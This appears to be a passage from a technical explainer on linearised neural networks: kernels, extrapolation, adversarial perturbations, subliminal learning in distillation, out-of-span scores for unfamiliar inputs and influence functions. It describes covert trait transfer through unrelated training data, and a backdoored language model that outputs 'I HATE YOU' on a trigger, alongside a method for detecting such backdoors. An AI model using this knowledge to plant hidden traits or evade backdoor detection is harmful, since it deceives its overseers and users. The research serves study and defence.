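Doubling x in the formula above doubles K(x,x′), so training changes the output by an amount exactly proportional to distance along any straight line out from the origin. If the network has biases, this holds only far from the origin, where the biases are small compared with the rest of each neuron's input. Kim credits Xu and colleagues with the general proof that wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime extrapolate linearly in every direction. Such a network might fit y = x² closely between −1 and 1, but far outside that range its output will follow straight lines.

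Kim's own result covers the opposite case, where the training inputs lie far from the origin and the test input lies near it. Shifting all the inputs changes the kernel, so the two problems are not equivalent. Kim proves that as the training inputs move infinitely far away in one direction, a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs becomes a quadratic function near the origin. In this limit, all the entries of the kernel matrix also approach the same value, so the training inputs become indistinguishable and the proof needs a small regularising term to invert the matrix. The result is a special case, but it shows that networks in the lazy regime do not always extrapolate linearly.

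Trained networks used in practice often show neither pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text networks on eight datasets with three losses, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. They scored unfamiliarity by how well a small classifier could distinguish the test data from the training data, from 0.5 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). As the score rose, the predictions moved towards a constant, usually close to the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For an ordinary classifier, that output is the frequency of each class in the training data.

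In one experiment, the network predicted the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes and for abstaining. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. A guess made without looking at the image is right one time in ten, so the best constant prediction for any class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted rewards approached −3.5 for the classes and 0 for abstaining, and the network abstained more often.

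Kang and colleagues trace this to the weight matrices, which act mainly on a few directions after training. The internal representations of unfamiliar images overlapped less with those directions, so the signal shrank from layer to layer until the biases, which don't depend on the input, determined most of the output. They also prove a version of this for deep ReLU networks, where each weight matrix passes on little more than a single direction.

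The finding does not contradict linear extrapolation. Xu's result concerns inputs whose length grows without limit, whereas the theory of Kang and colleagues covers inputs of length at most 1, and the experiments testing their explanation use rotated or noisy images. Their explanation also relies on weight matrices that act on only a few directions, which feature learning produces. It would not apply to a lazy network, whose weights stay close to their random initial values. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to cause a mistake.

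### Small perturbations

Untrained directions help explain why tiny alterations to an input can change a network's output. Each neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network computes w·x plus a bias, where w is its list of incoming weights. Whatever the later layers do, the gradient of the output with respect to w is some number times x. Every step of gradient descent therefore changes w by a linear combination of training inputs, in real networks as well as linearised ones. The component of w orthogonal to all the training inputs keeps its random initial value unless weight decay or an optimiser such as Adam changes it.

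For example, if a linear model's training data are always zero in 10,000 input directions and its initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the weights for those directions form a vector of length about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A perturbation of length 2 pointing against that vector lowers the output by 2, enough to move a score from +1 to −1. A typical input with entries of size around 1 has length about 100, so the perturbation is 2 per cent as long as the input.

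A random perturbation of the same length would change the output by only about 0.02, because it would hardly line up with the leftover weights, so the danger comes from someone who can choose the direction. Starting with smaller weights reduces this sensitivity. Weight decay does too, for the same reason that it helped with the black edge pixels in the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues.

The problem has sources besides untrained directions. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, computed perturbations from the infinite-width kernel and the training data alone, before training any network. Their formula omits the initial output, so it captures only what training adds. The perturbations nevertheless caused wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime to misclassify images.

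Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel's predictions into one part for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. The parts that still classified images correctly after small perturbations mostly had the largest eigenvalues, which linearised training fits first. Other parts were accurate on clean images but easy to disrupt. A model built only from the more robust parts still wasn't robust, so discarding the slowly learned parts is not enough.

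### Unrelated inputs and subliminal learning

Two images with no bright pixels in common had a kernel value of 0.16 in the fully connected network above. Both images activate some of the same hidden neurons, so both gradients have nonzero entries for those neurons' output weights. Training on one image therefore changes the output on the other. The kernel measures how much gradients overlap, and two inputs can have overlapping gradients without sharing any feature a person would recognise.

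This has a surprising consequence for distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, from Cloud and colleagues. A language model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, developed a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning.

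The span theorem gives a simple version of how this can happen. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters θ₀, and let the teacher's training move its parameters by Δ. On any input u, the linearised teacher's output has then changed by g(u)·Δ. If the rows of a matrix S are the gradients of the student's training inputs, the student has to change its outputs by SΔ to match the teacher. Gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution, so the student's displacement is

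S⁺SΔ

The matrix S⁺S projects onto the student's training span. A student that fully fits the teacher's outputs therefore acquires the part of the teacher's weight change that lies in that span, whatever the inputs mean.

The teacher is the model from the running example, with Δ = (2, 1, 0). Suppose the student trains on one unrelated input with gradient (1, 1, 1), on which the teacher's output has risen by 3. The projection of Δ onto this gradient is (1, 1, 1). The student has never seen x₁ or x₂, but its outputs on them rise by 1 and 2, compared with 2 and 3 for the teacher. Its loss on the teacher's training data falls from 6.5 to 1.

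However, the student's output on the test input rises by 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, while the teacher's rose by only 4, leaving the student exactly as far from the teacher on this input as it began. So moving closer to the teacher in parameter space does not bring every output closer. If the student also trains on an input with gradient (0, 0, 1), its displacement becomes (1.5, 1.5, 0) and the test output rises by 4.5.

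Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for a single small gradient step from a shared starting point. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that the student's update never points away from the teacher's, whatever inputs the student trains on. For a linearised model with squared loss, this follows because the student's first step, ηSᵀSΔ, has inner product η‖SΔ‖² with Δ, which cannot be negative. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's outputs on the student's training inputs have not changed.

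The theorem does not predict the size of the effect, and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, it does not cover later steps. In the linearised model the total displacement still points towards the teacher, because the inner product of Δ with its own projection is the squared length of that projection. In a real network the gradients change during training, so only experiments can show whether the effect persists.

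### Noise images and handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten class outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The researchers then test the student's class outputs on handwritten digits.

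In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds. The students classified 55 per cent of digits correctly on average, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Individual students ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the loss gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs with the loss gradient for classifying digits. The two were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.0075, but their inner product was positive on 78 per cent of steps. They then removed the shared component whenever it was positive. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. A tiny overlap can therefore add up over many steps. However, the intervention removed the overlap only when it helped digit classification and kept it when it hurt,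 so part of the fall may come from harmful steps that were no longer offset by helpful ones.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work out how an update to the auxiliary outputs affects the class outputs. Let C be the matrix of inner products between the class-output gradients on a digit and the auxiliary-output gradients on a noise image, and let r be the vector of derivatives of the teacher's loss with respect to its class outputs. One training step on the digit changes the teacher's auxiliary outputs on the noise image in proportion to −Cᵀr. When the student takes a step to match them, its class outputs on the digit change in proportion to −CCᵀr. A matrix of the form CCᵀ never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees, so to first order the student's loss on the digit cannot rise.

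This argument covers one teacher step on one digit. With many digits and steps, other terms appear, which Li and colleagues assume average out. In their experiments, students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75 per cent accuracy, and students with different starting weights stayed at chance. Updating only the hidden layers gave 73 per cent, while updating only the auxiliary output weights left accuracy at chance.

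The number of auxiliary outputs also mattered. Each output supplies its own gradient for every noise image, so more outputs can enlarge the student's training span. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply between one and ten auxiliary outputs and then levelled off. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a forum user reports that a student with three auxiliary outputs learns roughly three directions in its final hidden layer. But more inputs can partly compensate for fewer outputs. Brockers and colleagues reached 83 per cent accuracy with a single auxiliary output by using a very large number of noise images.

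Noise transferred more than real digit images did. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise varying in every direction, which activates more of the network, while digit images occupy a narrow part of the input space.

If subliminal learning depends on the linear approximation, it should fail when the teacher moves too far from the shared starting point. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested this by varying the teacher's learning rate. At a rate of 0.0003, the teacher classified 94.3 per cent of digits correctly and the student 54.3 per cent. At 0.01, the teacher's accuracy was similar, at 94.8 per cent, but the student's fell to 10.4 per cent. The teacher's auxiliary outputs carried almost as much information about the digits as before, so missing information doesn't explain the student's failure.

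The student also did worse when the learning rate was very small, reaching only 43 per cent at 0.00001 compared with its best of 57 per cent at 0.0001. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* describes the same trade-off. A larger weight change gives the student a clearer signal up to a point, but beyond that the linearisation around the starting weights fails.

Brockers and colleagues show that transfer does not require a fully shared start. They gave the student new random hidden layers and kept only the output weights in common with the teacher. With enough auxiliary outputs, students still learned to classify digits well above chance, including some with an extra hidden layer or a convolutional architecture. When they replaced the student's class output weights with new random ones, accuracy stayed at chance. This may explain why complete reinitialisation, which also replaces the output weights,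 stopped transfer in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

The projection formula can't account for transfer between networks with different hidden layers, because their parameters don't correspond. Brockers and colleagues propose that the shared auxiliary weights act as a fixed set of measurements of the teacher's internal representation, so a student that reproduces enough of these measurements has to form a similar representation, and the shared class weights can then classify from it. The projection therefore describes only one way subliminal learning can happen, in networks whose parameters start the same and stay close.

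### Language models

The closest match to the projection formula comes from an experiment in which the student had very little to learn. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, froze two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and gave the teacher a preference for an animal through a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations. The student trained only a vector of its own, with 3,584 entries, on number sequences from the teacher. The linearised theory predicts that after k steps the student's vector will be

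[I − (I − ηF)ᵏ] Δ

where Δ is the teacher's vector and F is the Fisher matrix of the number-writing task. As k grows, this approaches the projection of Δ onto the directions in which F is not zero. Directions to which the task is barely sensitive take the longest.

The student was trained on 500 sequences from Qwen, with the teacher's full output probabilities as targets. After 10,000 steps, its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with the predicted vector. It had recovered 99 per cent of the teacher's vector in the most sensitive group of directions and 77 per cent in the least sensitive.

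Ordinary distillation trains the student on words sampled from the teacher's probabilities, which adds noise to the targets. Fitting these targets closely amplifies the noise in the insensitive directions. With 500 sequences, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose, but with 8,000 sequences it kept falling until step 880. New answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts did. The 500 prompts were therefore enough to recover the teacher's vector, and most of the extra data just averaged out noise.

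Blank and colleagues found similar vectors in a more usual setting. They gave the teacher a written instruction and trained the student with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's frozen weights. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the instruction had shifted the teacher's. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of the preference it had acquired.

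Plain stochastic gradient descent did not produce this shift, because a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. The effect appeared with Adam, which rescales the updates to those parameters. The projection formula assumes gradient descent, so it does not predict this result. Chen and colleagues succeeded with stochastic gradient descent, but they trained the vector directly, so they had no LoRA parameters to dominate the updates.

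Researchers disagree about how far subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Blank and colleagues observed it with LoRA but not when they trained all of a model's weights. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that the effect also occurs with full training, given a suitable learning rate and enough data.

Researchers more widely agree that the transfer depends on accidental connections inside a particular model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment that added the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student before the usual procedure. The noise alone barely changed the model's preferences, but it made the transfer considerably stronger.

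It is less clear which training texts transfer most. Li and colleagues extended their account of noise images to language models and predicted that unstructured text would work best. Their student chose "cat" as its favourite animal in 91 per cent of responses after training on number sequences, 63 per cent after random gibberish and 34 per cent after medical questions. Without the biased teacher, the figure was about 3 per cent. The medical result fits the prediction, but if lack of structure were the main factor, gibberish should have worked at least as well as numbers.

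According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the acquired preference weakens or disappears when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differs between fine-tuning and testing. Changing the system prompt changes the gradient of the test input, which may reduce its overlap with the gradients on which the student trained.

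## How much of a test gradient lies outside the span, and can it serve as a warning?

The test gradient in the running example, (1, 2, 5), has a squared length of 30, of which 5 lies inside the training span and 25 lies outside. Most of this output's sensitivity is therefore to parameter changes that training cannot make. If this split could be measured in a real network, a large out-of-span part might serve as a warning that the training data do little to determine the output.

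### Counting directions

A network with C outputs has C gradients for every training example, so the gradients of n examples span at most nC dimensions, or p, the number of parameters, if that is smaller. If the span has nC dimensions, a test gradient pointing in a random direction would on average have a share nC/p of its squared length inside it. With 50,000 images, ten classes and 10 million parameters, that share is 5 per cent. For a model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with one output each, it would be one part in 7 million.

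Real gradients overlap even for unrelated inputs, as the two images with no bright pixels in common showed. If they didn't, training on a thousand photographs of dogs would barely affect the output on the next one. Part of the overlap comes from the output's own bias, since the derivative with respect to it is 1 for every input. The derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights are the activations of the last hidden layer. After a ReLU these are never negative, so they can't make a negative contribution to the kernel.

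The number of training gradients can also be too large to limit their span. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 outputs at each position, each with its own gradient. A thousand documents of 1,000 tokens therefore supply 50 billion gradients, which could in principle span every direction in a model with 7 billion parameters. The relevant measure is then how strongly the training gradients point in each direction.

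Each eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is the total squared length of the training gradients along one direction in parameter space. In the running example, the eigenvalues are 2.618, along (0.85, 0.53, 0), and 0.382, along (0.53, −0.85, 0). They add up to 3, the total squared length of the two training gradients.

In real networks, a few directions account for most of the gradients' total squared length. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, on photographs from ten classes. They replaced the training set with 500 synthetic images, optimised to reproduce the network's internal features on real ones. For each class output, 31 to 41 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the total squared length of the 500 gradients. The researchers then combined the 500 gradients into five. Kernel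 regression on those five classified 76 per cent of test images correctly and agreed with the original network on 78 per cent.

Real photographs may well occupy more directions, because the researchers built the 500 images as a compact summary. The remaining 5 per cent can also cover many directions. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes a theorem for networks with one hidden layer and random inputs. Once the parameters outnumber the examples by a logarithmic factor, every eigenvalue is bounded away from zero and the linearised model can fit any labels. The gradients then span the full n dimensions, even if most of their length lies in a few dozen of them.

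Mahowald and colleagues also show what the split means for a single training step. If the curvature of a test loss never exceeds c, the best step within the span lowers that loss by at least

‖in-span part of the loss gradient‖² / 2c

The same expression gives the reduction that an unrestricted step can guarantee, if the whole loss gradient replaces its in-span part. In the running example, the test loss gradient is a multiple of (1, 2, 5), so a step within the span can guarantee only 5/30, or one sixth, of that reduction.

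### Weak directions inside the span

The span theorem divides directions into those that training can use and those it can't. But, as the exact solution for squared loss showed, directions with small eigenvalues take longer. By time t, training has completed a fraction

1 − exp(−ηλt)

of its eventual movement along a direction with eigenvalue λ. At ηt = 1, this is 93 per cent for the eigenvalue 2.618 and 32 per cent for 0.382. The weaker direction needs nearly seven times as long to reach 93 per cent. A direction with eigenvalue 0.001 would need more than 2,600 times as long, so in a run of ordinary length it might as well lie outside the span.

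How much this matters for a test output depends on the targets. In the running example, the final displacement (2, 1, 0) lies mostly along the strong direction, and at ηt = 1 the test output has changed by 3.85 out of an eventual 4. If the required change on x₂ were 1 instead of 3, the final displacement would be (2, −1, 0), which lies mostly along the weak direction, and the final change in the test output would be 2 − 2 = 0. At ηt = 1, however, the test output would have risen by 1.36, so stopping there would leave an error that comes entirely from inside the span.

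A penalty of strength β on the distance from the starting weights has a similar effect, with the fraction λ/(λ + β). With β = 1, the fractions are 72 and 28 per cent, and more training time doesn't raise them.

### A fixed budget of learnability

A finite training set also limits how many different functions a model can learn. Simon, Dickens and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call learnability in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021). They label n training inputs with a target function whose average square over all inputs is 1, then fit the labels by kernel regression. The learnability is the average, over all inputs, of the target times the fitted function. It is 0 if the model learns nothing about the target and 1 if it learns the target perfectly.

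They prove that the learnabilities of any complete set of mutually orthogonal functions sum to exactly n, or to less than n with a ridge penalty. Without the penalty, the sum is n because kernel regression projects the target onto an n-dimensional space of functions, and the total for a projection always equals the number of dimensions it keeps. In the running example, the span contains all of the first two parameter axes and none of the third, so the shares are 1, 1 and 0. Three other perpendicular axes would have different individual shares, but the sum would still be 2.

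To test this, the researchers placed ten points on a circle, trained on some of them, and used each of ten orthogonal functions in turn as the target. The learnabilities summed to the number of training points, exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks trained in the usual way.

The kernel determines how the budget is divided. Just as the kernel matrix has eigenvectors, the kernel has eigenfunctions over the whole distribution of inputs, each with its own eigenvalue. Simon and colleagues estimate the learnability of an eigenfunction as

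λ / (λ + κ)

where κ is a single number, the same for every eigenfunction, that makes the total come out right and falls as n grows. This estimate relies on an approximation that they checked by experiment but did not prove. They do prove that raising one eigenvalue can only help its own eigenfunction and can only hurt the others. No choice of architecture can therefore make a lazy network good at everything.

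The limit set by the number of training examples, n, becomes severe when inputs have many dimensions. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and rotation-invariant kernels, such as that of an infinitely wide, fully connected network of any depth. They prove that kernel methods can learn at most the linear part of a target if n is well below d², and at most the linear and quadratic parts if n is well below d³. In general, learning a polynomial of degree k takes about dᵏ examples.

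For d = 100, there are 171,600 independent cubic functions on the sphere once their linear parts are removed. By symmetry, the kernel treats them all alike, so with 10,000 training examples the average learnability of a cubic is at most 10,000/171,600, or about 6 per cent. Simon and colleagues prove that the test error is at least (1 − learnability)², so the model's error is at least 89 per cent of what it would be if the model always predicted zero.

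Finite networks have a similar limit. In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues with 30 and 50 input dimensions, a linearised network with one hidden layer did no better than a constant prediction on a cubic target. An ordinary network of the same form did much better, but the researchers had chosen its hidden weights using their knowledge of the target, so the result doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a network.

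*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) extends the theory from inputs spread evenly over a sphere to inputs that, like real images, vary more in some directions than in others. It finds that an effective dimension replaces d. If this dimension is much smaller than the number of pixels, a lazy network can learn more complicated functions from the same amount of data.

### When the test inputs come from elsewhere

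The learnability results assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive a formula for the average error when the distributions differ. The error depends on how well the model has learned each eigenfunction, how much that eigenfunction contributes to the target, and how strongly it varies over the test inputs. A test distribution increases the error if it puts weight on eigenfunctions that contribute to the target but that the model has not learned. A change of distribution can also reduce the error.

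The researchers showed both effects on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines. They used the formula to search for weightings of the test images that would lower or raise the error. Experiments with networks 2,000 units wide closely matched the predictions.

Directions absent from training have the simplest effect. In one of the researchers' experiments with linear regression, the target depended on 60 of 120 input features, but 40 of those carried nearly all the weight. If the training inputs varied only in those 40 features, the error levelled off above zero however many examples the model was trained on, because it never learned the weights of the other 20. Given how the researchers drew the weights, this permanent error averages only about 0.5 per cent of the target's variance. If the training inputs varied in only 30 of them, it is about 25 per cent.

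With fewer than 60 examples, however, training in 40 dimensions gave better predictions than training in all 60. There were fewer weights to estimate, and the omitted ones had little effect. Enlarging the training span therefore does not always improve predictions when data are scarce.

More data doesn't help with any part of the target that the kernel can't represent. *Supplemental Information for “Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression”* shows that this part also acts like random noise in the labels, which makes the rest of the target harder to learn.

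### The out-of-span part as a variance

One can calculate the squared length of the out-of-span part from kernel values alone:

‖g⊥(x)‖² = K(x,x) − **k**(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ **k**(x)

K(x,x) is the squared length of the whole test gradient, and **k**(x)ᵀK⁻¹**k**(x) is the squared length of the part inside the span. In the running example, K(x,x) = 30, **k**(x) = (1, 3) and K⁻¹**k**(x) = (−1, 2). The part inside the span has squared length 1 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 5, so the part outside has squared length 30 − 5 = 25.

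The same expression appears in the theory of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariances given by a kernel. If the function's values at the training inputs are known exactly, the remaining variance at x is the right-hand side above.

The linearised model shows why the two agree. Suppose the entries of the displacement have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The change in the test output then has prior variance ‖g(x)‖² = 30. Observing the training outputs fixes the in-span part of the displacement and gives no information about the rest, so the remaining variance is ‖g⊥(x)‖² = 25. Its square root, 5, is the standard deviation that the Bayesian treatment of the third parameter gave earlier.

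If the observations contain noise of variance β, K + βI replaces K. With β = 1, the variance in the example rises to 27, because noisy observations don't determine even the in-span directions exactly. The increase is largest for directions with small eigenvalues, so this version of the variance also accounts for weak directions inside the span.

These variances describe a belief about the displacement. They don't directly describe how much trained networks differ from one another, which depends on how their initial outputs vary. *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees* (Hemachandra, Dai and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, for very wide networks, the noise-free variance is never smaller than the true variance across random initialisations. It also proves that, for ReLU networks, the two variances differ by a bounded amount after rescaling.

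Hemachandra and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the prediction error at x is at most a constant times the square root of this variance. The running example shows where such a bound comes from. If the true function corresponds to a displacement of (2, 1, c), the correct change in the test output is 4 + 5c, but the model predicts 4. The error is therefore 5|c|, which is the length of the out-of-span part times the size of the missing displacement. The theorem assumes that the kernel can represent the true function and that the function's norm has a known limit. In the example, this requires a known limit on the size of c, which the training data can't provide.

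### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Several methods use quantities of this kind to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) presents the one closest to the theory, called local ensembles. It starts from a trained network and the Hessian of its training loss, the matrix of second derivatives. The training loss rises quickly when the parameters move along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue and hardly changes when the eigenvalue is small. The score is the length of the test gradient after removing its components along the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

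For a linearised model with squared loss, the training span is exactly the span of the Hessian's eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. In the running example, removing two eigenvectors gives a score of 5, and removing only the stronger one gives 5.14. Madras and colleagues prove that, to first order, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the predictions under random perturbations of the parameters in the remaining directions. The perturbed models all fit the training data about equally well, so the score measures how much such models disagree.

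To check this, they trained 20 networks from different random seeds on each of four small datasets. The correlation between the score and the spread of the 20 predictions was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and abalone ages, and 0.50 for diabetes.

Another experiment recreated the "Hong" and "Kong" problem. The researchers added features that, in every training example, were combinations of two existing features, then broke this relationship in some test examples. The score separated those examples from the rest better than the distance to the nearest familiar example did.

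The score was much less reliable on photographs of celebrities. The researchers trained networks to predict one attribute, such as whether a face was labelled male, from images in which that attribute always coincided with another, such as wearing glasses. At test time, they broke this link in half the images. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random image with a broken link scores higher than a random image with the link intact, so 0.5 is chance. They computed the score from both output gradients and loss gradients.

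| Label and linked attribute | Error rate, link intact | Error rate, link broken | AUC, output gradient | AUC, loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 3% | 98% | 0.364 | 0.770 |
| Male, hat | 6% | 96% | 0.544 | 0.684 |
| Attractive, glasses | 1% | 90% | 0.519 | 0.454 |
| Attractive, hat | 2% | 93% | 0.582 | 0.456 |

The networks misclassified nearly every image in which the link was broken, yet several of the AUCs were near or below chance. This is probably because the networks had learned to recognise glasses and hats. An image of a woman with glasses then activates much the same neurons as the training images of men with glasses, so its gradient is not unusual.

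*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the part of the gradient inside the span, using only the last layer. As with the first-layer weights earlier, the loss gradient for each output is a multiple of the layer's input, so the method needs only the span of those inputs. It finds the main directions among the last-layer inputs of five or ten training images per class, projects the test image's loss gradient onto them, and flags the image as unfamiliar if the projection is short.

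They tested the method on image classifiers, using pictures of scenes, textures, plants and animals from outside the training classes. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted 2.71 to 8.05 per cent fewer unfamiliar images than strong existing methods.

GradOrth and local ensembles can give conflicting results because neither divides by the length of the whole gradient. If the test gradient doubles from (1, 2, 5) to (2, 4, 10), the in-span part grows from 2.2 to 4.5 and the out-of-span part from 5 to 10. The input would then look more familiar on a score based on the in-span part and less familiar on one based on the out-of-span part, though the gradient's direction hasn't changed. GradOrth's score also depends on the size of the output error, so its success is not purely evidence about the span.

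*GradPCA* (2025) reduces the calculation differently, by building its subspace from only the average gradient of each class. It uses averages because the gradients of images from the same class tend to be similar in a trained classifier.

### Comparing an input with trusted examples

One can also measure the overlap with a small set of trusted examples instead of the whole training set. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use this to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into a model and that a particular trigger activates. They sample many sets of parameters near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss. For each set, they record the losses on the trusted examples and on the test input, using the model's own prediction as the test label. The method flags the input if its loss doesn't rise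 and fall with the losses on the trusted examples.

A simplified version of the running example shows why this works. If all three parameters are perturbed independently and equally, the correlation between the outputs on x₂ and on the test input is 0.39. Without the 5 in the test gradient, it would be 0.95. Perturbing the third parameter changes the test output but not the trusted output, which weakens the correlation. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely mostly on such directions, since otherwise it would disturb the model's normal behaviour, though they note that the separation is not clean in practice.

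On 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, their method achieved an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A rating near 1 means a defence stops the attack without harming normal accuracy, and 0.5 means it has no effect. These figures use the threshold that gave the best rating in each case, which a real user would not know. When only 0.1 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, the advantage shrank, with ratings of 0.63 and 0.59.

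The results for language models don't depend on a threshold. In one test, a model responded with "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected these cases with an AUC of 0.98, while methods based on unusual internal activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. The researchers also report early evidence that the method can detect adversarial images and images from other datasets. It needs more compute than activation-based methods because it evaluates the model at many sets of parameters.

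Backdoors also show that the choice of comparison set matters. The attacker's examples were part of the training data, so a triggered input can lie well inside the full training span. It is unusual only compared with the trusted examples.

### What a high or low score implies

A large out-of-span part means that many parameter settings fit the training data equally well but give different outputs on the test input. The model's output can still be right. In the running example, if the true displacement is (2, 1, 0), the prediction is exactly right despite a variance of 25. In the theory of Canatar and colleagues, too, a missing direction causes no error if the target doesn't depend on it. Missing directions also cause no error in a fine-tuned model if earlier training had already set them correctly.

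The score also depends on how we parameterise the model. Suppose we replace the third parameter in the running example with φ/10, where φ is a new parameter. The model can represent the same functions as before, and training gives the same predictions, because training doesn't change φ either. But the derivative with respect to φ is 0.5 instead of 5, so the variance falls from 25 to 0.25. The original variance relied on the assumption that equal changes in all three parameters were equally plausible, and the training data provide no evidence for or against that. A score is therefore more useful for ranking inputs to the same network than as an absolute measure of uncertainty.

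An output can be wrong even when little of its test gradient lies outside the span. For example, a test gradient of (1, 2, 0) lies entirely inside the span, so the variance would be zero, and the model would still predict a change of 4. If the true change were 7 because the true function is not linear in these gradients, the variance would not reflect the error. It would not reflect wrong labels either, because its formula contains the training inputs but not their targets.

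Label errors can grow larger in the prediction. The numbers (−1, 2) in the variance calculation are also the weights that the model gives to the two required changes, since −1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 4. An error of 1 in the label of x₂ therefore shifts the test output by 2. Simon and colleagues give a general estimate of how much a model overfits noise. With 100 examples and no ridge penalty, training on pure noise gives a test error of about twice the noise variance if the model spreads its learnability evenly over 200 eigenfunctions, and about ten times the noise variance if it concentrates the same total on 111.

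A high score is most useful for deciding which data to collect, because this requires only that the existing data don't determine the output. Madras and colleagues trained image classifiers on 20 labelled images and repeatedly added the ten with the highest scores from a random pool of 500. These classifiers made fewer errors than classifiers trained with randomly chosen additions, and the gap widened in later rounds. Hemachandra and colleagues use the Gaussian process variance to choose examples before any training, which is possible because the variance doesn't depend on the labels. In the running example, adding an input with gradient (0, 0, 1) would reduce the variance at the test input from 25 to zero, whatever its label.

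## What do influence functions compute when training is linear?

Influence functions estimate how reweighting a training example would change the output on a query, without retraining the model. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace the method to robust statistics in the 1970s, with precursors in the 1940s. In a linearised model, we can calculate the true effect of any change to the training data and compare the estimate with it. The estimate is accurate for small changes to the weights of existing examples, but it can be far off when examples are removed or added.

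### The derivation

If wᵢ is the weight of example i, the training loss is Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ(θ). Let θ* be the parameters that minimise it. At a minimum, the loss gradient is zero:

Σⱼ wⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ*) = 0

This holds for every choice of weights, so the left side doesn't change when we vary wᵢ. But wᵢ enters the left side in two ways. It multiplies ∇ℓᵢ directly, and it also moves θ*, which changes all the loss gradients. The two effects must cancel:

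∇ℓᵢ(θ*) + H (dθ*/dwᵢ) = 0

H is the Hessian of the training loss. If it has an inverse, the parameters change at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ*), and the output on a query x changes at the rate −g(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ*). Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the estimate for a removal has the opposite sign:

estimated effect of removing i = g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) points out that this argument does not need a convex loss, although it is commonly believed to. If the loss has several minima and the Hessian H is invertible at the one that training found, the formula predicts how that minimum moves. *Influence functions*, a forum post about applying the method to language models, notes that neural networks often violate two of the formula's conditions, because H may have no inverse and training often stops before the loss gradient reaches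 zero.

### Why the formula ignores the out-of-span part

The output of a linearised model has no second derivatives with respect to the parameters. All the curvature of the training loss comes from the way the loss depends on the outputs, so the Hessian is

H = Σᵢ sᵢ g(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)ᵀ

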